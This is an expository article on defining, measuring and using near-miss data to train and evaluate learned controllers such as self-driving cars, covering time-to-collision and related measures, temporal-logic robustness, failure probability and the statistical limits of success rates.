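# Near-Miss Data for Training and Evaluating Learned Controllers

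## Learned controllers and the idea of a near miss

A learned controller, or policy, is a program obtained by training that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Such programs drive cars, fly drones and move robots. Engineers judge them mainly by success rate, the share of test episodes that complete the task without failure. Failure means an event the controller must avoid, such as a collision, a fall or leaving the road. A near miss, or close call, is an episode that ended without failure but passed through a state from which failure was likely or only narrowly avoided. A success rate counts it the same as an episode that never came close to failure. Industrial safety staff, airlines and highway engineers have collected close calls for decades because they learned too little, too slowly, from accidents alone. Whether builders of learned controllers should also collect them,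 and how they should use them, are newer and less settled questions.

A car is turning left across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. One attempt, from the approach to the far side of the junction, is an episode. The state at any instant is everything that affects what happens next, including the position, speed and heading of the car and every other road user, the traffic lights, and how wet the road is. The controller receives only part of the state, through cameras and other sensors, and outputs either steering and acceleration or a short path for simpler software to follow. In one episode, an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, so it will reach the crossing point in four seconds. The turning car starts now and takes three and a half seconds to get clear, which leaves half a second to spare. If it had started one second later, it would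 have crashed unless the other driver braked.

### Copying experts, and trial and error

Imitation learning trains a controller to copy recorded experts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the expert did, $\pi_\theta$ is the controller with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. For the left turn, the data might be some thousands of turns by human drivers, and training adjusts the parameters until the controller's path lies close to theirs. Collisions appear nowhere in the formula. With a plain distance as $L$, a path half a metre too far left costs as much as one half a metre too far right, even if only one of them clips another car. The recordings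 are also short of trouble: Yang and colleagues point out that they contain few recoveries from error, presumably because competent drivers seldom need to make one.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answer with a reward, a number that scores what the controller did, and uses trial and error to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. If the controller earns $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ at successive moments, its score for the episode is typically $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the left turn, a designer might give one point for reaching the exit and minus a hundred for a collision. Because some trials end in collisions, most take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the car and its surroundings respond to each action. Many builders now first train the controller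 by imitation for basic competence, then refine it with rewards.

### What changes when the controller drives by itself

An open-loop test gives the controller a moment from a recorded drive and scores the plan it produces, but the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions determine its next inputs, so if it starts a turn badly, it has to finish from a poor position.

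Driving models can do much worse when they have to drive than when they only have to plan. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released models on 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets from driving logs. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark whose basic test is a four-second plan made from one logged frame, the four models with a score produced acceptable plans for 86 to 95% of turns. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%.

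One reason is that open-loop scores cover the states that the expert reached, while closed-loop scores cover the states that the controller reaches. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this reason first. It also cautions that closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the software that carries out the plan. These results do vary a great deal. WA-JEPA, one of the six models, passed 68% of turns in the simulator on which its developers report results and 9% in another. Open-loop scores also have some value. Across eight methods with results on both kinds of benchmark, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's score and closed-loop driving. But eight is a small sample, and a ranking can be right even if every method in it turns badly.

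Gao and colleagues also compared passed turns with failed ones and found very little difference before the junction. In one simulator, they ran every turn from eight slightly different starts. On some turns, a model passed from some starts and failed from others. In four out of five runs on these turns, the car's heading ten metres before the junction was within 2 degrees of its heading in the passing runs, but two in five of those runs still failed. The runs diverged inside the junction, where one car corrected its heading and the other drifted, usually off the road. Only about a tenth of failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

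Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to a turn, toward the model's weaker side, made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, a median of less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns on which it was tried. Some of the passes were therefore near misses, a few degrees from failure, and the pass rate did not show which ones.

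A common remedy for this kind of drift is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The controller drives, a teacher supplies the right action for each state the controller reaches, and training continues on those examples. Gao and colleagues tried it on a lane-keeping model not designed for such turns. The model's pass rate in the training simulator rose from 19% to 51% after further training on driving logs, and to 76% after the closed-loop stage. Leaving out the examples from the controller's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 points in the training simulator, and by 14 and 15 points in two simulators the model had never trained in.

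### The curse of rarity

A controller that passes 76% of its turns produces plenty of failures to study, but a good controller produces few. Over 1,000 left turns, a controller that fails once in ten will fail about 100 times. One that fails once in 100,000 will almost certainly not fail at all, and its builders cannot tell from this whether the true failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in 5,000.

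Liu and Feng (2022) named the problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The events of interest are so rare that most of the data contain hardly any information about them, and they become rarer as safety improves. Human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so validating a car on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

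In training it shows up as noise. Each training step draws a batch of examples, computes for each one a gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters so as to improve the objective) and moves along the average. Let $B$ be the safety-critical examples and $P(B)$ their share of the data. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, the version that appeared in 2024, assume that the gradients of the uneventful examples average out to zero. Setting those gradients to zero then leaves the expected step unchanged, and it cuts the variance:

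$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P(B)}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

With one critical example in a million, ordinary training has at least a million times the variance of training that ignores uneventful examples. This factor also assumes that gradients are about as large on uneventful examples as on critical ones. Liu and Feng expect that to hold roughly at the start of training, while the parameters are still random, so the figure is less reliable for a controller that already drives well. Ignoring uneventful examples removes noise but doesn't supply more critical ones, and a random batch of 1,000 still contains, on average, only a thousandth of a critical example.

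Close calls matter here because they enlarge $B$. In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough. They argue that the critical set should also include near misses in which the car avoided a crash, because otherwise the gradient reflects penalties but not rewards. In the left turn, a crash is evidence that something went wrong in that gap, whereas a close call in the same gap contains an action that worked.

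### Where learning from close calls comes from

The idea of a near miss is much older than learned controllers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich estimated that of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. Later writers drew this as a triangle. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) shows that Heinrich's "major" category included any case reported to an insurer, and that most of these cases were neither deaths nor fractures. Heinrich concluded that minor injuries were the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents, and generations of safety managers worked on that principle. However, Manuele could not locate the underlying data and doubts that they existed.

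The US system for reporting aviation close calls grew out of a crash. On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same fate on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew had reported the ambiguous chart to United's anonymous reporting programme, and word reached United's other pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no accepted way to tell everyone else quickly. In 1975 the FAA set up a confidential, non-punitive reporting system and had NASA run it as a neutral party. The system began operating in April 1976 and has since collected more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

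In the Dulles case, a single close call had already exposed the hazard that killed the next crew, so the argument from it, unlike Heinrich's, does not depend on a ratio between small events and large ones.

Accident counts at a junction can vary widely from year to year. *Traffic Conflict Techniques for Safety and Operations* (Parker and Zegeer, 1989) lists the accidents at one junction over nine years: 10, 24, 12, 20, 18, 14, 20, 10 and 14. A highway engineer with only a year or two of these counts could not have said what was normal. In 1967, researchers at General Motors proposed counting traffic conflicts, which are more frequent than accidents and occur when one road user's action forces another to brake or swerve. Observers sat in a parked car 100 to 300 feet from the junction and tallied conflicts by type.

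Left-turn conflicts, in which a turning vehicle crosses directly in front of an oncoming one and forces it to brake or weave, had their own category. *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) reproduces figures from a federal trial in three states, which recorded 28 of these conflicts per 1,000 opportunities and 15 accidents per 100,000 conflicts. These rates imply about four accidents per million opportunities, and some 6,700 conflicts for every accident. Conflicts are a surrogate measure, a quantity that engineers record in place of crashes because they can observe it more often. Glennon and Thorson were unimpressed by most of what the trial's researchers went on to claim for it.

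A conflict is also an unusual thing to count. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong observe in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that the working definitions are all counterfactual, meaning that no crash happened but one would have if things had gone differently. The measure of closeness determines what has to differ and by how much.

### Three proposals for using them

The builders of the car that cleared the junction with half a second to spare can use that episode in several ways, and a good argument for one use doesn't necessarily support the others.

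Engineers can log a near miss without changing the controller. People may then use the record to find a cause, as the United pilots did, or count such records to estimate how often the car will crash. One well-documented episode can be enough to find a cause, but estimating the crash rate requires many episodes and a stable relation between near misses and crashes.

One way to use near-miss data is to upweight it, which gives those examples more influence in training by sampling them more often or multiplying their loss. This changes the mix of examples but not the goal of training, and it directly addresses the curse of rarity. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, a July 2026 announcement of work led by Henry Liu (the Liu of Liu and Feng), reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track.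 In the team's simulated testing, near misses occurred a thousand times as often as crashes. However, training a controller mostly on emergencies makes it overestimate how common they are.

Builders can instead put the margin into the objective, so that half a second to spare earns less than two seconds. This changes what the controller optimizes, even in episodes where nothing dangerous would have happened, and a car that gives margin too much weight may wait at a junction indefinitely. Yang and colleagues report that driving rewards already often include time to collision (the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed) alongside collisions, progress and smoothness. Some builders use NAVSIM's score, which contains such a term, directly as the reward. However, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found that the leading methods now score so close to the maximum on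 that term that it adds little to a ranking of them. A margin that nearly every plan already satisfies also leaves little for training to improve.

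## How a near miss is defined and measured

Logging, upweighting and rewarding near misses all require a rule that a computer can use to identify them. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring the time left before two vehicles would collide, which engineers still use. Researchers have since added many other measures, based on distance, braking, written safety requirements or the estimated chance of a crash. The choice matters because two measures can give opposite results for the same few seconds of driving.

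### Distance, time and braking

The simplest measure is minimum clearance, the smallest distance to an obstacle over the whole episode:

$$d_{\min} = \min_t d(t)$$

In the left turn with half a second to spare, the oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres a second and the turning car leaves the crossing point at 7, so the two come within about 3 metres of each other. Measuring clearance requires no prediction, and it works as well for a drone or a robot arm as for a car. But clearance leaves out speed and direction. A car driving past a row of parked vehicles may have less than a metre of clearance for a whole street without anyone calling it a near miss.

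Time to collision (TTC) brings in speed. Dividing the gap by the closing speed works for a car directly behind another, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, gives a more general definition:

$$\mathrm{TTC}(t) = \min\{\tau \ge 0 : d(\hat p_1(t+\tau),\, \hat p_2(t+\tau)) = 0\}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the predicted positions of two road users and $d$ is the distance between them. If the predicted positions never meet, TTC is infinite.

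TTC depends on how the cars' motion is predicted. One second into the left turn, the oncoming car is 45 metres away and three seconds from the crossing point. If the prediction includes the turning car's acceleration, that car clears the crossing point in time and TTC is infinite, but if it assumes the car keeps its current low speed, the car is still in the oncoming car's path and TTC is about three seconds. The review therefore finds TTC a good measure for car following but much less valid at junctions, at least with most prediction models.

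TTC also changes from moment to moment, so somebody has to decide how to turn a whole episode into one number. The usual choice is the lowest value. Another is the value at the moment when a road user first takes evasive action, which traffic engineers call time to accident. Two further options start from a threshold $\tau^*$:

$$\mathrm{TET} = \int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t) \le \tau^*]\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{TIT} = \int \max\big(0,\ \tau^* - \mathrm{TTC}(t)\big)\,dt$$

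Time exposed TTC (TET) is the number of seconds that time to collision (TTC) stays at or below the threshold, while time integrated TTC (TIT) also accounts for how far below the threshold it falls. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds and two cars both reach a minimum TTC of 1 second. If one stays below the threshold for 0.2 seconds and the other for 3 seconds, the second car's TET is 15 times as high. The review finds no general answer to which of these measures is best and calls for experiments to compare them.

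Post-encroachment time (PET) needs no prediction. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other arriving there:

$$\mathrm{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

For the left turn, PET is 4.0 minus 3.5, or half a second. The US Federal Highway Administration plots this kind of encounter as two curves of distance against time, and marks when the crossing vehicle begins to encroach and when the other vehicle begins to brake. PET can mislead when a driver brakes. If the oncoming driver brakes so hard that the car arrives at 6.5 seconds instead of 4.0, PET rises to 3 seconds, which makes an emergency look like a comfortable gap.

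Required deceleration measures the braking itself. A car that brakes steadily at a rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres. To stop within a distance $d$, it therefore needs at least

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

If the obstacle is moving steadily in the same direction, $v$ is the closing speed. The oncoming car could have stopped before the crossing point by braking at a gentle 1.9 metres per second squared (m/s²) from 60 metres away. From 20 metres, it would have needed 5.6 m/s², close to the 6.5 m/s² that *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) assumes is a car's maximum deceleration.

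The same arithmetic gives the time left to act. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 6.5 m/s² needs 17.3 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car has 12.7 metres, or 0.85 seconds, before it must brake. This is an example of time to manoeuvre, the latest moment at which a given manoeuvre still prevents the collision.

*Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, which describes a Federal Highway Administration-sponsored study, recommends measuring time to collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET), deceleration rate, maximum speed and the difference in speed between the vehicles for each conflict. The last two help indicate how severe a crash would have been, which TTC and PET do not measure.

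### Cases that break the formulas

The table applies three of these measures to situations in which one road user is close to another.

| Situation | Distance | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 30 m/s, leader at the same speed | 10 m | infinite | 0 |
| Pedestrian standing ahead, car at 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² |
| Pedestrian standing ahead, car at 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.07 s | 112.5 m/s² |
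| Pedestrian standing beside the car's path, car at 15 m/s | 1 m | infinite | 0 |

The follower is not closing the gap, so its TTC is infinite however near it is. Its headway, the gap $d$ divided by its own speed $v$, is only a third of a second. Suppose the leader brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard after a reaction time $r$. The follower covers $vr$ metres before it starts to slow down, so the final gap is $d - vr$, and the cars avoid a collision only if $r$ is less than the headway. If both brake at 6.5 m/s² and the follower takes a full second to react, it hits the leader about two seconds after the leader starts to brake.

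*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes an anticipatory measure for this "blind region" of car following. According to the paper, time to collision (TTC), a modified TTC and required deceleration are still the most widely used measures for vehicles in the same lane, although drivers seem to rely at least as much on headway and braking cues as on TTC.

When a pedestrian is directly ahead, clearance is the same whether the car is travelling at 2 or 15 metres a second, but time to collision (TTC) and required deceleration differ. The car can stop easily at the lower speed, while no road car could stop in time at the higher one. If the pedestrian stands one metre to the side, the predicted paths do not meet at either speed, so neither TTC nor required deceleration indicates danger. But the pedestrian may step into the car's path, which takes 0.7 seconds at a walking pace of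 1.4 metres a second. The car needs about 30 centimetres to stop at the lower speed and 17 metres at the higher one.

Worst-case time to collision (TTC) is the shortest TTC across every path either road user could take, including unlikely ones. This produces false alarms. On an ordinary two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the line, so worst-case TTC is short almost every time two cars pass each other.

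### Distance from a written requirement

A gripper must touch the cup it grasps, so the goal is zero clearance, and a closing speed of a few centimetres a second is part of doing the job well. A near-miss measure for grasping therefore has to start from what the robot should do.

Signal temporal logic is a language for writing requirements about quantities that change over time. For the gripper, an engineer might require that it always stay at least 5 centimetres from a glass beside the cup, and that it hold the cup with a force of 2 to 8 newtons at some point within 4 seconds. A robustness value shows whether such a requirement was met and by what margin it was met or missed.

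In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) show why the margin matters by comparing two signals that satisfy the same requirement: if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. A little noise makes one of them fail. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a satisfying signal as its distance from the set of signals that violate the requirement, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. If the robustness degree is 3, every signal that stays less than 3 away from the recorded one also satisfies the requirement. The robustness degree is negative for a signal that violates the requirement.

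Computing that distance directly can be hard, so software usually builds a value up from the parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give rules equivalent to these:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) \ge 0,\ t) &= f(x_t) \\
\rho(\text{not } \varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
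\rho(\text{always}_I\ \varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\text{eventually}_I\ \varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are requirements, and $I$ is a window of time. "Always" uses the value at the worst moment in the window, because a single violation breaks the requirement, and "eventually" uses the value at the best moment, because meeting the requirement once is enough. A positive result means the requirement holds. For "always stay at least 5 centimetres from the glass", the result is the minimum clearance minus 5 centimetres, so minimum clearance is a special case of this measure.

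The gripper example also shows a weakness, which is that margins in different units can't be compared without a common scale. Suppose the gripper comes within 7 centimetres of the glass and its grip peaks at 4 newtons, leaving margins of 2 centimetres and 2 newtons. Which margin is smaller depends on how the designer scales them. Dividing distances by 5 centimetres and forces by 3 newtons makes the distance to the glass the tighter constraint, but dividing distances by 1 centimetre instead makes grip force the tighter one. The logic doesn't determine which scale is right.

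Donzé and Maler also point out that signals with the same robustness can differ in timing. They draw three signals that satisfy the requirement "be positive at some moment in this window" and have the same peak, hence the same robustness. One is positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one almost misses the deadline. They propose measuring time robustness, the amount by which events could shift earlier or later without changing whether the requirement is met. The turning car could leave the crossing point up to half a second later and still be out before the oncoming car arrives, so its time robustness for that requirement equals its PET. Engineers can also use robustness values to guide a search for failures, since the values shrink as an episode approaches a violation.

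### A scale learned from ordinary driving

Defining a near miss requires choosing how small the margin must be. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that a time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds has no agreed meaning, and that many episodes below 1.5 seconds end safely. Jiao concludes in the dissertation *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that risk needs a continuous measure, because no hard boundary separates traffic conflicts from safe interactions.

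Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, built such a measure, the generalized surrogate safety measure (GSSM). They trained it on recordings of everyday driving from several datasets, without labels for crashes or risky moments. The model learns what normal interactions look like and scores how far a new interaction departs from them toward danger. In principle, a 10-metre gap at 30 metres a second can score as risky despite its infinite TTC, if most drivers in the data leave more room.

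The test set consisted of 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version of GSSM, which used only the road users' motion at each instant, reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm. The area summarizes the trade-off between them over all alarm thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 39 metres in that time, more than twice the braking distance of 17 metres. Adding interaction patterns and context, such as the state of the road surface, improved the results. Jiao and colleagues report that GSSM beat existing measures on both accuracy and timeliness in rear-end, merging and turning encounters.

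This is good evidence that a measure can detect danger without training on labelled crashes. It is weaker evidence about how the alarms would perform in everyday traffic, because precision depends on how common danger is. Danger is rarer on a normal commute, so a larger share of alarms at the same threshold would be false. A norm learned from drivers presumably also includes their bad habits, so if most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, that would count as normal there.

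A risk score is also not in itself a probability. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that measures with a threshold identify near misses but do not by themselves estimate how likely a crash is.

### The probability of failing from here

The failure probability of a state $s$ under a controller $\pi$ is

$$p^\pi(s) = P(\text{failure before the episode ends} \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi)$$

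A near miss is a safe episode in which this probability was high at some point. Li and colleagues similarly propose that, for crash prediction, a near miss is a case without a crash in which a model's estimate of the crash probability exceeds a threshold.

Defining a near miss by the probability of failure has several advantages. It converts metres, seconds and newtons to a common scale, so an engineer can compare a tight grip with a tight turn. Under this definition, a close following distance or a pedestrian beside the road is dangerous to the extent that the car ahead is likely to brake or the pedestrian is likely to step out. The probability also depends on the controller's abilities. At 30 metres a second and a gap of 10 metres, a controller that reacts in a tenth of a second can cope when the car ahead brakes, but one that takes a second will crash.

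A threshold on failure probability also limits the ratio of near misses to failures. If engineers flag every episode in which the probability reaches 10%, and the probabilities are right, at least a tenth of the flagged episodes should end in failure. Every failure is flagged, because its failure probability reaches 100% by the end, so on average there are at most nine near misses for each failure. In the federal trial of conflict counting, the ratio was about 6,700 to one, which puts the failure probability of an average conflict at roughly 0.015%. The observers in that trial were therefore counting events far milder than those likely to end in failure.

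The strongest objection is that the failure probability depends on the controller as well as the situation. Retraining the controller changes the failure probability of states it has already visited, so a log of near misses goes out of date with each new version. Two controllers may also pass through identical states and have different numbers of near misses. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to fix one controller but awkward for a regulator who wants to compare several.

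The direct way to estimate the probability of failure from a given state is to restart a simulator from that state many times and count the failures. If the true probability is 1%, it takes about 10,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points. A 20-second episode recorded ten times a second contains 200 states, so scoring all of them this way would take two million runs.

The engineer must also decide what may vary between runs. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) tested a driving planner in a deterministic simulator, where the same start always leads to the same end. If the controller is also deterministic, failure probability is zero at every moment of every safe episode, so no episode counts as a near miss. To measure near misses, the engineer has to add sensor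 noise or let other drivers act differently, and the failure probability then depends on how much variation is added. Counterfactual definitions of a traffic conflict have the same problem.

Nishiyama and colleagues use a variant that avoids part of the trouble. Their threat function is the probability of failure if the car takes action $a$ now and then follows a fixed baseline policy $\eta$:

$$T^\eta(s, a) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \eta)$$

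The baseline picks actions at random, so the probability of failure can lie between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic simulator. Because the baseline is fixed, the scale stays the same when engineers retrain the controller they are testing. But a random driver fails in many states that a competent one would handle easily. Safety value functions in control theory instead assume the best possible control.

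Failure probability seems the right guide for choosing among measures that are easier to compute, because it explains why each of them fails in the cases it does. However, it is a poor quantity to log directly without a simulator that engineers have reason to trust. It also needs a companion measure of severity, because it assigns the same value to a 10% chance of a scratched bumper and a 10% chance of a death.

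### Luck, skill and other people's mistakes

Two near misses can have the same clearance even though the controller prevented a collision in only one of them. Suppose one car drives through a junction without detecting a cyclist, who brakes just in time, and another car stops half a metre short of a child who has run into the road. One way to tell the episodes apart is to replay them with a change. If the cyclist brakes slightly later, the first car hits the cyclist, because its controller did nothing to prevent the collision. If the second controller doesn't brake, its car hits the child. Liu and Feng's argument that near misses contain an action that worked applies to the second controller. Training a controller to copy the first would teach it to drive through junctions without checking for cyclists.

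In other episodes, someone else causes the danger and the controller has already responded correctly. Nishiyama and colleagues found many such episodes when they tested a planner with hand-written rules among cars that followed policies trained by reinforcement learning. They combined 50 of these policies with 300 starting layouts in each of two junction scenes, for 15,000 runs per scene. In one scene, the tested car goes straight on while an oncoming car turns right across its path. Because traffic in Japan drives on the left, this is the mirror image of the left turn, seen from the oncoming car. The team recorded the lowest TTC in each run and replayed near misses from a set in which the other drivers behaved much alike. In many of them, the tested car was already yielding to a driver who turned without slowing down. The low TTC was due to the other driver's behavior, and the team judged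 that such cases were not necessarily important for testing the planner.

To judge whether a collision was relevant, they rewound it by two seconds and ran the planner with up to 100 other parameter settings. If none of these avoided the crash, they tried a cautious policy that sampled 30 actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest threat. With varied traffic, the right-turn scene produced 153 collisions. Other settings would have avoided 75 of them, the cautious policy avoided another 63, and neither avoided the last 15. In the second scene, where cars crossed from the side, neither avoided 80 of 235 collisions. Some of the unavoidable crashes happened because another car left its course and drove at the tested car.

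Nishiyama and colleagues advise against using this check on near misses, because a car that is already behaving safely does not always need to avoid them. They left a definition of relevant near misses to future work. A reasonable first test is whether a better action by the controller earlier in the episode would have kept the failure probability low. Waiting would have kept it low for the car that turned left with half a second to spare, but the car that yielded probably had no such action available.

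Ghazal and colleagues use a cheaper test of avoidability that needs no reruns. They count a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ m}, \qquad a = 6.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

At 15 metres a second, that is 18.8 metres. The test does not check whether the car could steer into the free space in time, and its developers describe the constants as heuristics and the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. They also ran it in two set-ups with different rules for the tested car's speed. With the same driving software, 40% of collisions were avoidable in one set-up and 80% in the other, so avoidability under this test does not depend only on the surrounding traffic.

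### What else a near miss can look like

A near success is an episode that failed but almost succeeded, such as a grasp that holds until the cup is a centimetre above the shelf. Its signed safety margin is slightly below zero, while that of a near miss is slightly above. A small change could reverse either outcome, but only the near miss counts toward the success rate.

Machine-learning engineers also collect hard examples, on which a model's training loss is high, and out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. Neither has to involve danger. A controller that stops two metres from where the expert did in an empty car park has produced a hard example, and a horse-drawn carriage far down an open road may be out of distribution. The left turn with half a second to spare is a near miss but may be neither, because the controller may have trained on thousands of similar turns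 and almost perfectly copied an expert who also left little time.

Whether a near miss is also a counterexample depends on the requirement. The left turn satisfies "never collide" but violates "always leave at least one second". Tightening the requirement in this way makes near misses count as failures, so they are easier to search for, but it also rules out some turns that a good driver would make.

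Human takeovers are harder to classify. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, nobody can observe what the controller would have done next. It may have been about to hit something, or a nervous driver may have intervened just before it braked. Rerunning the last few seconds in a simulator without the takeover can give an estimate of what would have happened. If a team logs every takeover as a near miss, its count will rise when it hires more cautious drivers.

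## What a success rate leaves out

When a controller passes every test, its builders still don't know how often it fails. Suppose it fails in a share $p$ of runs, and one run's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

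If a controller passes all $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound is 14% after 20 passes and 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the passes alone cannot show that. A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If 1,000 runs consist of 50 near-identical repeats of each of 20 junction layouts, they provide little more evidence about junctions in general than 20 runs would, and the bound should be closer to 14% than to 0.3%.

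In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to road deaths. American traffic produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

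Fleets have grown since then. The robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But a fleet's software changes many times over that distance, and miles driven by old versions are weaker evidence about the current version.

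Success rates do expose bad controllers quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. A system with that crash rate has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash. But showing that a system is at least as good as the average human driver, who has 3 crashes per million miles, takes a million crash-free miles.

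### Two controllers with the same record

Controllers A and B each drive past an obstacle 1,000 times without hitting it. Their minimum clearance averages 1.0 metre in both cases, but it varies more for B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres against 0.2 for A. If the clearances follow a normal distribution and a clearance of zero or less means a collision, the chance of a collision is

$$P(\text{collision}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 1.0}{\sigma}\right)$$

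where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A collision is 5 standard deviations from the average for A and only 3.3 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average clearance | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Collisions in 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the collision rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expected passes under 0.4 m in 1,000 runs | about 1 | about 23 |
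| Closest 1% of passes | under 0.53 m | under 0.30 m |
| Collision chance per run, if normal | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10,000 |

Controller B is about 1,500 times as likely to collide as controller A, but it still has a 65% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without a collision. It would take about 7,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing B collide at least once. Close passes reveal the difference in far fewer runs. In 200 runs, B can be expected to make four or five passes under 0.4 metres, while A has about a one-in-four chance of making any.

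The collision chances in the last row are less certain than the counts of close passes. In 1,000 runs, A's closest pass is typically about 35 centimetres from the obstacle, so the runs provide no data on closer passes. The collision chances assume that the normal curve still holds at those distances. If it doesn't, they could be too high or too low.

Suppose B has an emergency brake that reliably stops it 20 centimetres short of anything. It will still make about 23 close passes, but almost never collide. Now suppose that once in 1,000 runs, A's camera misses the obstacle and A drives into it. A then collides more than twice as often as B would without the brake, but its other clearances look as good as before. A also has a 37% chance of succeeding in all 1,000 runs, so its builders may see neither a collision nor an unusual number of close passes.

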